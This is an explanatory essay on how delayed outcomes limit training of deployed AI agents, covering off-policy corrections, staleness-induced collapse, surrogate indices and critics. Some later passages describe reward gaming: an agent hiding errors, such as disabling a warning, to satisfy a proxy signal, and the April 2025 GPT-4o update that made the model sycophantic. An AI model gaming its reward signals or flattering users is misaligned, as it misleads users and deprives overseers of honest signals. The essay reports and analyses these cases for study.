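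In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes a way to avoid some of the waiting. People at work often judge for themselves whether something went well. An agent that could do this reliably would learn from many tasks on the day it did them. Greenblatt thinks current AI is worse than people at this self-checking, particularly when training rewards the agent for passing its own checks. Self-checking also can't reveal what nobody could know yet, such as whether a customer will renew.

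Delay also weakens Patel's prediction that the company with the best model will attract the most users, learn the most from them and pull further ahead. Suppose the leader gets 10 × B_crit outcomes per update and a rival gets B_crit. By the formula for K, the leader needs 110 updates for every 200 the rival needs, so it learns 1.8 times as fast with ten times the data. If both had ten times as many users, the leader would be only 9% faster. When outcomes take months, the rival can stay close with far fewer users.

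Slow feedback makes it more valuable to start deployment early. Patel notes that Anthropic reportedly used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it, and predicts that companies will no longer be able to delay releases that long. For skills that depend on quarterly outcomes, a company that waits four months loses at least one full round of learning from customers.

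## Updating while outcomes are still outstanding

A developer can start a new cycle before the previous one finishes. Suppose the billing agent's outcomes take 90 days to arrive. The developer can release a version on day 91 trained on the outcomes of day 1's work, another on day 92 trained on the outcomes of day 2's work, and so on. The agent gets no updates for the first three months, then one every day.

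Daily releases use each outcome within a day of its arrival, so the current version has learned from more recent work. If outcomes take 90 days to arrive and a developer updates only once every 90 days, the most recent work the current version learned from is 90 to 180 days old, or 135 days on average. With daily releases, it stays about 90 days old.

Consecutive updates don't build on one another's results, though. The version released on day 500 trains on work by the version from day 410, and the outcomes for the 89 versions in between are still unknown. The version that learns from day 500's work comes out on day 590. (FutureWorld's loop has the same pattern, with a lag of two days instead of 90.) Each chain of versions that learn from one another therefore adds about four versions a year, the same as the number of useful update cycles without overlap. If the agent has to succeed at one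 stage of a job before it can discover the next, it still waits 90 days between discoveries. The value of the other updates depends on how much a model can learn from work that is 90 versions old.

### What the delay costs when choosing among options

The clearest theoretical results are again for bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of options. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies the case where the result of each choice arrives late and the learner has to keep choosing in the meantime. How much the delay hurts the learner's results depends on whether the world is stable.

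In a stable world, each option's rewards always follow the same distribution, so a result is equally informative whenever it arrives. The learner can keep a queue of results for each option and work through them as if there were no delay. If it wants another result for an option and the queue is empty, it goes on using that option until one comes in. It can't overuse an option by more than the number of results outstanding, G. The delay therefore adds a fixed amount to the regret, or lost reward. If R(n) is the regret over n tasks without delay, then, leaving out constants,

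$$R_{\text{stable}}(n) \approx R(n) + G$$

If the world can change arbitrarily, an old result may be useless by the time it arrives. The method that Joulani and colleagues analyse for this case runs G + 1 separate copies of the learner, which take turns. A copy that is waiting for a result sits out until it comes, so no copy ever experiences a delay. But each copy handles only a small share of the tasks and learns nothing from the others. The total regret is

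$$R_{\text{changing}}(n) \approx (G+1)\, R\!\left(\frac{n}{G+1}\right)$$

If R(n) is √n, a typical rate, this equals √(G + 1) times the regret without delay. At 1,000 tasks a day and a 90-day wait, G is 90,000 and the multiplier is about 300. In the table, a loss of 1 means the full value of one task.

| | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 365,000 | 1,825,000 |
| Loss without delay | 604 | 1,351 |
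| Loss added by the delay, stable world | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Total loss, changing world | 181,000 | 405,000 |

In the stable world, the loss falls from 25% of all work in the first year to 5% over five years. In the changing world, it falls only from 50% to 22%, because the delay keeps causing losses.

Adding customers doesn't reduce these shares, because ten times the traffic means ten times as many outstanding outcomes. At any level of traffic, the loss is about 90 days' worth of work in the stable world and √(90t) days' worth after t days in the changing world.

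The figures are pessimistic in some ways. The 90,000 applies when a wrong choice loses the whole value of a task. If the worse of two options succeeds only ten percentage points less often, the delay adds about 9,000. "Arbitrary" change also includes the changes that would hurt the learner most, and most businesses face conditions far milder than that. The figures are also upper limits on the loss. Joulani and colleagues believe that the contrast between adding and multiplying is real, but matching lower limits exist only for learners that also find out how the rejected options would have done, which an agent never does.

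### How far a model can move on old data

Training a language model isn't a choice from a fixed list, and the basic update formula needs a correction when an older version took the actions. The usual one multiplies each token's contribution by the importance ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}$$

where β(a | s) is the probability that the old version gave to the token. If the current version is half as likely to write it, the token counts half as much. The developer has to record β while the agent works, but this is cheap. With 90 million rollouts outstanding and 10,000 tokens in each, it takes 900 billion numbers, or 1.8 terabytes at two bytes each.

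An exact correction for a whole rollout would multiply the ratios of all its tokens, so small differences would compound. If the current version is 1% more likely to write each of 1,000 tokens, the rollout gets a weight of about 21,000. Most methods therefore approximate this by correcting each token separately. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* that the approximation works only while the two versions are close. In their experiments on a model with 30 billion weights, fully on-policy training was the most stable. When they made several updates from each batch, they had to add clipping, which ignores tokens whose ratio has left a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. They also needed a fix specific to models that use only some of their weights for each token.

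Old data can also make a model overshoot, which is one reason Cursor keeps its training on-policy. If the billing agent asked a clarifying question in 5% of tasks and each daily update raised that share by one percentage point, the share would reach 95% before the outcomes of the first update came in.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how much a model can change before training collapses, meaning that reward drops suddenly and severely. GRPO is the method used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In the experiments, one copy of a model answered mathematics problems while another copy trained on the answers. The answering copy received the new weights only once every S updates. The table shows the results, which were identical for models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights.

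| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | Collapse after 32 updates | Collapse after 32 | Collapse after 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Collapse after 64 | Collapse after 64 | Collapse after 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Collapse after 160 | Collapse after 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | Collapse after 320 |

When S doubles, the highest stable learning rate roughly halves. Every run was stable when S times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and every run collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or above.

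This has an important implication for daily releases. In this kind of training, the distance that the weights move in one update is roughly proportional to the learning rate η. If η can't exceed some constant c divided by S, then over the S updates in one wait

$$S \times \eta \le S \times \frac{c}{S} = c$$

The total movement during a wait has a fixed limit, however many updates the developer splits it into. Switching from daily to hourly updates would multiply S by 24 and divide the largest safe update by 24. With a 90-day wait, the developer could reach this limit about four times a year, which is no more than the number of useful update cycles.

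Song and colleagues didn't test this. It is an inference from small models that were trained without any special correction for old data and whose lag returned to zero at every refresh. The billing agent's data would always be 90 updates old, so its limit might well be lower.

A developer who updates once a day should also worry about how late a collapse can come. Lowering the learning rate sometimes only postponed the collapse, and rewards could rise for a while before they fell. At S = 32, training at the lowest rate in the table collapsed after 320 updates, which would be more than ten months of apparently good progress. At a slightly lower rate, 0.8 × 10⁻⁷, the larger model ran for about 1,400 updates without collapsing.

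### Methods that tolerate old data

Better corrections can greatly raise the limit. *Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports that old data can be as informative as fresh data but is difficult to use without destabilising the model. Its method, M2PO, limits the spread of the importance ratios by leaving out the tokens with the most extreme ratios. With data at least 256 updates old, M2PO matched on-policy training on models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. At one update a day, the billing agent's data would be only 90 updates old.

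Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, refreshed the training data only four times in a whole run. In each round, the model answered a large set of questions and then trained on its answers for 1,024 updates.

They first worked out why this normally fails. With the standard clipping range, training ignored more and more tokens as the model changed, and progress stalled. With a much wider range, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed. The collapse came from answers that had scored below average. Training makes such answers less likely, and after many updates the model would almost never write some of their tokens. But training kept adjusting the text after those tokens, even though the model would now almost never reach it. Leaving that text out of training prevented the collapse, but leaving out only the unlikely tokens did not.

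μ-GRPO uses the wide range and drops an entire below-average answer if it contains a token that has become extremely unlikely. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks. The standard training column is for data refreshed every four updates, and the other three columns are for data refreshed every 1,024 updates.

| Model | Standard training | GRPO, old data | M2PO, old data | μ-GRPO, old data |
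|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6% | 18.3% | 21.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 46.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 28.1% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 50.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 67.8% | 68.6% |

For a developer who can collect only one round of data a quarter, the 1,024 rounds used in standard training would take 256 years. μ-GRPO did about as well with four rounds, which would take one year. It also worked for programming, where it raised a model's score from 8.2% to 38.6%, compared with 39.3% for standard training. Fresh data still helped a little. With the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 45.7% when all the data came from the untrained model and 48.0% with four rounds.

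These results also show that the limit on movement depends heavily on the set-up. Here, even plain GRPO lost only four to nine percentage points at 1,024 updates per round, whereas in Song and colleagues' runs it could collapse at eight.

There are reasons for caution. μ-GRPO fell two points short of standard training on Qwen3-8B. Tian and colleagues also tested each model every 200 updates and reported its best result on the same benchmarks, so a run that got worse later would still score well. A developer who waits 90 days for outcomes has no such benchmark for deciding when to stop. All of these experiments also used mathematics or programming problems with automatic scores, whose meaning doesn't change with age.

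Other studies find that smaller amounts of staleness already have a cost:

- Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, let a model with 8 billion weights train on data up to a set number of updates old. Early learning was slower the older the data could be, and the slowdown was clearest at eight updates.
- *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for all three training methods it tested when the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. Its own correction helped at every level but didn't remove the decline.
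- In *BAPO* (2025), older data made the model's choices lose their variety sooner, which leaves it with fewer new approaches to learn from.

A rollout's age is only a rough guide to how outdated it is. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, 80% to 95% of tokens still passed as on-policy even at 16 updates per batch. Li and colleagues therefore measure how much the model's probabilities for a text have changed since it was written. By that measure, a rollout from 90 versions ago can be nearly up to date if the current agent would still do the same thing.

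Real outcomes also arrive out of order. One bug surfaces after a week and another after a year, so a single day's outcomes may come from hundreds of versions of the model. In *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) prove that correcting each token separately can still lead to the right policy when the data comes from such a mixture. Their update also penalizes the model for moving away from a recent version of itself. Their practical method departs from the conditions of the proof, but it beat GRPO in all seven comparisons on off-policy data, by up to 2.58 percentage points. The models were small, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights.

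The proof requires the old versions to have had some chance of taking every action that matters. Reweighting old data can make better use of what an old version tried, but it can't show what would have happened if that version had tried something else. If last quarter's agent never offered a customer a payment plan, its rollouts contain no evidence about how well payment plans work.

### When the model or the world changes during the wait

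A model may be replaced before the outcomes of its work are known. Cursor announced three models between May and early December 2026, or roughly one every three months. That is about as long as the production bug in the billing example takes to appear.

If a model stays in service for L days and outcomes take w days to arrive, only the outcomes of its first L − w days of work arrive in time to train it. With a 120-day life and a 90-day wait, that is 30 days of work. The first version trained on any of those outcomes comes out on day 91, so the improvements are in use for at most 30 days. If the outcome is a renewal a year later, it arrives too late to train the model.

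The developer can try to train the new model on the old one's rollouts, but importance ratios are of little use between two unrelated models, which can assign very different probabilities to the same text and may not even divide it into the same tokens. Written lessons, like the banking agent's rules, transfer better, and examples of successful work can also transfer. Lessons from failures are less certain to help, because the new model might never have made the same mistake.

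Even if the model isn't replaced, lessons from outcomes go out of date as tax rules change and the company rewrites parts of its billing program. If half of the remaining lessons go out of date every year, 84% still hold after 90 days. If half go out of date every 90 days, only 6% still hold after a year.

*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Botos, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how delayed labels affect accuracy on four collections of images arranged by date. At each step, a model classified a new batch of images and then received the correct labels for an earlier batch. In all four collections, accuracy fell as the delay grew, and extra computation recovered only part of the loss. Twelve existing methods that also learned from the newest, still unlabelled images did no better than plain training on the older labelled images with the same amount of computation.

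The paper's own method did better in most cases. It trains on the old labelled images that most resemble the newest ones, which have no labels yet. The table shows three of the collections.

| Collection | Accuracy lost, delay of 10 steps | Accuracy lost, delay of 100 steps | Share recovered, 10 steps | Share recovered, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos to place on a map | 4.5 points | 8.6 points | 33% | 16% |
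| Landmarks | 7.8 points | 9.3 points | 100% | 87% |
| Yearbook portraits | 5 points | 34 points | 1% | 0% |

The billing agent's developer could do something similar, because it knows today's tasks before it knows their outcomes. If many customers suddenly ask about a new kind of invoice, the developer could focus training on old rollouts that involved similar invoices. This works only if some old rollouts resemble the new tasks. The yearbook model performed poorly when men's appearance changed in the 1970s and no older portraits looked like the new ones.

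The losses for the map photos are probably a poor guide to the effect of long waits. That collection has 39 million images, so a delay of 100 steps covers only about 0.03% of it, yet half the loss appeared within the first ten steps. The places can hardly have changed that quickly. A more likely reason, which Botos and colleagues mention, is that similar images tend to arrive in bursts, so a model with immediate labels can often repeat a recent answer. An agent whose successive tasks come from unrelated customers would lose much less from a short delay. The yearbook portraits are a better guide to long delays, because 100 steps cover about a third of that collection's timeline.

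### Fast outcomes arrive first

An agent usually does many kinds of work, and some produce outcomes much sooner than others. If training uses whatever outcomes have arrived, it can favour work with quick results.

*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) describes an agent that writes programs to train other models. Many copies of the agent worked at once, and the training system updated the model as results came in, so programs that finished quickly had the most influence. On one task, predicting which online requests for a free pizza would succeed, the agent soon settled on a very simple statistical method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. Other methods scored higher but took longer to run.

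Yang and colleagues describe the bias with a formula. Over a training period of length T, the total contribution of an action x to the update is about

$$G_x = \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}\, A_x \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)$$

where π(x) is the probability of choosing x, Δt_x is how long it takes, and A_x is how much better than average it does. If two actions are equally likely, one that takes a second contributes 60 times as often as one that takes a minute. The correction multiplies each result by its duration, which cancels the Δt_x in the formula. (In practice, they divide the duration by the batch average to avoid very large updates.)

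With this correction, the agent tried slower methods and found some that scored higher. It still drifted towards faster programs as training went on, so the correction only reduced the bias.

The formula assumes that the computers divide their time between actions in proportion to π, which isn't true of every system. If each computer instead picks a new action whenever it finishes the last one, it will complete both kinds equally often in the long run. The bias then comes mainly from the start of training, when only quick results are in, and from time limits that cut off slow programs.

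A deployed agent is closer to this second case because it keeps working on other tasks while it waits for outcomes. Suppose half of its 1,000 daily tasks have outcomes after an hour and the other half after 90 days. Once the first 90 days are over, 500 outcomes of each kind arrive every day, which matches the mix of tasks. Multiplying each outcome by its wait would give the slow ones 2,160 times as much weight as the fast ones, a far worse distortion than the one the weighting was meant to fix.

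The harm comes in the first 90 days, when the developer receives 45,000 fast outcomes and no slow ones. If the agent trains on the fast outcomes every day, it picks up habits that suit the fast tasks, and the developer can't tell whether those habits hurt its performance on the slow ones. When the slow outcomes arrive, they come from a version of the agent that hadn't yet formed those habits. This happens again each time the developer switches to a new model.

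Some ways of handling old data make the bias permanent. If a developer discards everything more than 30 versions old, outcomes that take longer than that to arrive never affect training. Ordinary clipping has a milder version of this effect, because tokens in older rollouts are more likely to fall outside the permitted range. Li and colleagues point out a similar problem in training on automatic checks. Hard problems tend to take longer to answer, so rejecting old answers can tilt training towards easy problems.

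*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) estimates how much reward the agent earns per unit of time and penalizes each action by that rate multiplied by the action's duration. This is sensible for time the agent spends working, since a slow program keeps a computer busy. But applying the penalty to waiting time as well would teach the agent to prefer work with quick results, even though waiting for a customer's decision uses none of its resources.

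A simple safeguard is to train on a day's work only once all its outcomes are in. Yang and colleagues rejected the equivalent for their agent because computers would stand idle until the slowest program finished. A deployed agent avoids that problem because it has plenty to do in the meantime. But it would learn from its fast tasks only as often as from its slow ones, with about four useful update cycles a year instead of more than a thousand. A compromise is to keep training on the fast outcomes but limit how much they can change the model until the first slow ones arrive.

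## Training on early signals that predict late outcomes

A developer can predict a slow outcome and train on the prediction instead of waiting. A week after the billing agent's edit, the developer knows whether the engineer kept the edit, how many follow-up fixes it needed and how often the customer has used the agent since, but not whether the edit will corrupt an invoice in the spring or whether the customer will renew. Early measurements like these are called proxy signals, and the developer can learn from old records how they relate to bugs and renewals.

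If seven days of proxy signals are enough, the billing agent gets 49 cycles a year instead of the four that a 90-day wait allows, and each cycle can build on the results of the last. Those results are predictions of the later outcomes, so the extra cycles help only if the predictions are good.

### The surrogate index

In medicine, a surrogate is an early measurement that replaces a late one, as tumour size does for survival in some cancer trials. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one prediction, using old records and a new experiment. The old records contain the early measurements S, the late outcome Y and background facts X, such as customer size. The new experiment contains S, X and the action W that each person or customer received, but Y hasn't arrived yet.

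The developer first uses the old records to fit the surrogate index, which is the average late outcome for each combination of early measurements and background facts:

$$\mu(s, x) = E[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$$

The next step is to calculate μ for everyone in the new experiment. If the experiment assigned the action at random, the estimated effect on the late outcome is the average μ among those who received the action minus the average among those who didn't. In a linear model, this is the same as multiplying the action's effect on each early measurement by that measurement's weight in the old data, then adding up the results.

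The estimate is correct if two further conditions hold:

- **Surrogacy.** The action affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. Among customers with the same S and X, knowing which action they received says nothing more about Y.
- **Comparability.** The early measurements predict the late outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the old records.

Athey and colleagues prove that a developer can't tell from these two data sets whether the conditions hold, because neither set records both an action and a late outcome for the same person. The developer has to assume the conditions hold or wait for the late outcomes.

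### A test on job training

In the 1980s, California ran a programme called GAIN to help welfare recipients find work. Researchers assigned people to it at random and followed them for nine years. In Riverside, where 4,405 people took part and 1,040 did not, the programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

Athey and colleagues held out the late Riverside results and tried to estimate them from the early ones. They fitted the index to the records of 13,725 people in three other places, using employment, earnings and welfare payments as surrogates. The table compares the index with simply assuming that the early effect on employment will last.

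| Quarters of data | Early effect | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Riverside's programme urged people to take any job they could find, so employment jumped early and the gain later faded. After six quarters, the early effect was almost twice the true effect, while the index was within 0.3 points of the true effect. The index's standard error was 0.6, half that of the nine-year measurement, because a prediction leaves out much of the random variation in people's later careers.

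Athey and colleagues could test the conditions because they also had the late outcomes. With data from one quarter, surrogacy clearly failed, because participants did 5.2 points better than their early measurements could explain. With six quarters, the unexplained part was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Comparability failed even with six quarters, since employment ended up about one point lower for people in Riverside than for people elsewhere with the same early record. The estimate may have stayed accurate despite this because a shortfall that is the same for participants and non-participants cancels out when the two groups are compared.

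The result depends heavily on the conditions. Without the surrogacy condition, a researcher with six quarters of data can only place the true effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

### When an action bypasses the measurements

Suppose the billing agent's old records show that customers who use it every week in their first month renew 90% of the time, and other customers 50%. A new version closes tickets faster by patching over symptoms. Customers like the speed, so more of them become weekly users. Later in the year, however, the patches cause invoice errors that lower every customer's chance of renewing by 15 percentage points. (The numbers are invented.)

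| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users in the first month | 60% | 80% |
| Renewals predicted from weekly use | 74% | 82% |
| Actual renewals | 74% | 67% |

The index predicts a gain of eight points, but the new version loses seven. Surrogacy fails because the invoice errors affect renewals without affecting first-month use. Adding more customers wouldn't correct the prediction, but adding another measurement might, such as a careful reviewer's verdict on whether each edit fixed the cause of the fault. Athey and colleagues describe a similar case, a clickbait advertisement that people click without being interested in the product. Also measuring time spent on the seller's website would reduce the error.

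A prediction can also get the direction wrong when a change affects the late outcome only through the early measurement. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that greatly increases use among subscribers who were unlikely to leave anyway and slightly reduces it among those very likely to leave. Average use rises, but more people cancel. Loyalty affects both use and renewal, so predictions from the old data overestimate how much extra use helps. A developer who can measure loyalty can include it in X. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to some cases where nobody can measure it directly.

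Tests in business are fairly encouraging. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the surrogate index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. But targeting customers by their revenue alone over the first one to six months did no detectably better than the existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study at Netflix, concludes that under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more and shorter tests outweighs the loss of reliability.

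Companies also use cruder methods. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes the "autosurrogate", which estimates the long-run effect on a measure as the short-run effect on the same measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. For GAIN after six quarters, the right factor would have been about 0.55, but nobody could have known that at the time.

### Updating a two-month forecast every day

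A surrogate index usually gives one prediction at a fixed time, but a forecast can also improve as data comes in. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) studied how Spotify could find out which new podcasts people keep listening to. The outcome was the number of days a listener played a show in the 59 days after first hearing it. The full result therefore took 60 days, but each day in between showed whether the listener had come back.

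Their model starts from what happened to older shows. It records how much shows differ on each day, how noisy individual listeners are, and how strongly each day's listening predicts every other day's. For a single day's data, the update to a new show's forecast is

$$\hat r_{\text{new}} = \hat r_{\text{old}} + \frac{\text{Cov}(\bar r, \bar z)}{\text{Var}(\bar z) + \sigma^2/M}\,(z_{\text{seen}} - z_{\text{expected}})$$

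Here r̄ is a show's average number of active days, z̄ is the share of its listeners who return on the day in question, σ² is the noise from one listener, and M is the number of listeners so far. The fraction is small when the sample is small or when returns on that day only weakly predict the total.

Suppose new shows average four active days per listener, and 20% of listeners return on the second day. The share who return has a standard deviation of eight percentage points across shows, and each extra point is associated with 0.15 more active days. If 30% of a show's first 100 listeners return, the forecast rises from 4 to 5.2 days. With only ten listeners, the same share would raise it to 4.4. The full model does the same kind of calculation for all 59 days together, so five days of data also change the forecast for the other 54.

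Real listening was quite predictable. With enough listeners, eight days of data explained 50% of the variation between shows, and a month explained 95%.

The system used Thompson sampling to choose recommendations. For each show, it drew a random value from the current range of plausible forecasts, then recommended the show with the highest draw. Shows with uncertain forecasts sometimes got high draws, so the system still recommended them occasionally until more data narrowed the range.

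McDonald and colleagues simulated 180 days of recommendations using recorded listening to 200 new shows. They compared four kinds of feedback:

- The system that waited for full results had to choose blindly for the first 60 days and performed poorly.
- A system that looked only at whether listeners returned on the second day did about as well as the daily forecasts for a month. It then settled on a few shows that weren't the best and stopped improving.
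- The system with daily forecasts kept improving and clearly beat both.
- An imaginary system that received all 60 days of data at once did best, but the daily forecasts came closer to it than to either of the others.

The daily forecasts also outperformed the alternatives when a new show replaced one of the 60 every day, which is closer to how a real catalogue changes.

An agent's developer could use this method to choose among candidate versions. But podcasts are an easier case because the final result is the sum of the daily results, part of which the system has seen by the end of the first week, whereas a renewal is a single decision at the end of the year. *Impatient Bandits* notes in its appendix that the surrogacy and comparability conditions matter when the target isn't an exact sum of the early results. Training also changes an agent to improve whatever the developer rewards, while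 a podcast doesn't change to improve its second-day figures.

### Learning towards a predicted return

Reinforcement learning has its own way of predicting late rewards. A value function V(s) estimates the total future reward from situation s. Temporal-difference learning improves that estimate by comparing it with the next one:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here r is any reward received in between, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If renewal is worth 1 and γ is 1, V is the predicted chance of renewal. If V falls from 74% in January to 60% in February, after the customer has complained twice, δ is −14 points. In February, eleven months before the outcome is known, the training system can already move the January estimate part of the way towards 60%. The agent can also use δ in place of Ψ in the policy update, which makes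 its January actions less likely.

The prediction for December still has to come from actual renewals. If it is wrong, the error spreads back month by month to January, because each month's estimate is trained on the next month's.

A developer can also wait longer before relying on a prediction. The estimate after k steps is

$$\hat A^{(k)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

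When k is small, most of the estimate comes from the prediction. If k reaches the end of the task, the estimate uses the true outcome, and the value function is only a baseline.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) measured when such a predictor, known as a critic, is worth having. The study compared PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO, which instead compares several attempts at the same task, in more than 1,200 training runs. Every attempt received its true score as soon as it ended, so the critic didn't reduce waiting time. It was used to reduce noise by estimating which steps deserved credit.

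A critic makes each update less noisy, but its errors can push updates in a wrong direction. If 1 means that an update points exactly along the true gradient, the expected accuracy of its direction with B attempts is about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where ν measures the noise and c is the accuracy that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose a critic cuts ν from 2,000 to 200 but also cuts c from 1 to 0.7.

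| Attempts per update | With critic | Without critic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The critic helps up to about 1,500 attempts. Beyond that, its errors do more harm than the noise it removes, and no amount of data can raise the accuracy above 0.7.

The experiments broadly followed this pattern. For agents that carry out tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update. PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 hours of GPU time instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts, the two methods were level, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less computation. On a simulated pendulum, GRPO needed more attempts per update on longer tasks to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic's predictions. It did so at 4 attempts when the task had 5 actions, at 256 when it had 25, and at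 65,536 when it had 200.

These critics had unusually good information. For the terminal tasks, they could see the grading tests and the correct final state, which the agent couldn't. A critic can't see next year's renewal decisions, because they haven't been made yet.

When outcomes arrive late, predicting them also lets a developer run more training cycles, a benefit that Wei and colleagues had no reason to measure. Predicted outcomes allow about 12 times as many cycles as waiting 90 days. With plenty of data, a c of 0.7 and steps of equal size, the agent would make roughly 8.5 times as much progress per quarter, despite the less accurate direction. But this holds only while c stays at 0.7. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the critics that relied most on predictions became less accurate guides as training went on, even though they received true scores at every update.

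### Checking the predictor

A developer can check a prediction only when the true outcome arrives. If the developer updates the billing agent every week and bugs take 90 days to surface, the developer makes about 12 updates before learning whether the first one reduced bugs. For annual renewals, the number is about 49. The same delay affects the predictor, because the newest complete data for fitting it always comes from agent versions that are about 12 or 49 updates old.

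Training changes the relation between the signals and the outcome. In the old records, edits that needed no follow-up fixes were mostly good, because the agent had nothing to gain by hiding errors. Once training rewards the absence of follow-up fixes, the agent can gain by hiding errors, for instance by turning off a warning that would have sent the engineer back to the code. The predictor scores these edits as highly as good ones, and the old records contain too few of them to show the difference. Composer's clarifying questions similarly protected its score without improving its work.

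Even without such tricks, choosing whatever has the best prediction also selects for errors in its favour. Suppose the true effects of an agent's possible habits have a standard deviation σ_t, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation σ_e. If both are normally distributed around zero and independent, a habit with a predicted gain g has an average true gain of

$$g \times \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

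Half the predicted gain is real if the errors have the same standard deviation as the effects, but only a tenth is real if the errors' standard deviation is three times as large. A/B tests, such as Netflix's, usually use the index to evaluate a change that somebody has already designed. Training searches a huge number of possible changes for those with the highest score, so it is much more likely to find changes that the index overrates.

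When late outcomes arrive, the developer can repeat Athey and colleagues' surrogacy test by checking whether, among edits with the same early measurements, knowing which version of the agent made an edit still helps predict bugs. If it does, the measurements are missing something, and the developer should add others or refit the index. Keeping a random share of customers on an older version makes the comparison fairer, because both groups then experience the same tax changes and price rises.

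A cautious developer would limit how much the agent can change between these checks, as they would when fast outcomes arrive before slow ones. The limit should be stricter when the agent can more easily improve the signal without improving the outcome. The agent can do this easily with a satisfaction score, but less easily with the amount of work a customer keeps giving it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

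A well-known failure involved users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which arrive within seconds. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training included a new reward based on these ratings.

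This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

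Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released it because of the positive results from users. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

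The A/B tests were a weak check because they measured much the same thing as the new reward: whether people liked the answers. A model trained to please users should do well on such a test even if its advice is bad. The expert testers' impressions were a better early signal in this case. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

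OpenAI could correct the mistake within days because flattery is visible in the answers. If the update had instead made ChatGPT's career advice slightly worse, users might have liked the advice just as much, and the harm could have taken years to show. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case isn't a clean test of short-term feedback. Still, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

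### Rewards from real consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI will need to learn mainly from its own experience to go far beyond human knowledge. They would rather train agents on the consequences of their actions than on "prejudgement", in which a person scores an action without seeing what it leads to. An agent trained on prejudgement can't discover a strategy that is better than the rater realises, because the rater will score it too low.

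"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes "grounded" rewards, which measure effects in the world. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. People can also provide grounded rewards, for example by reporting that a cake tasted good after eating it. An expert's judgment of the recipe isn't grounded in this sense, because it only predicts how the cake will turn out.

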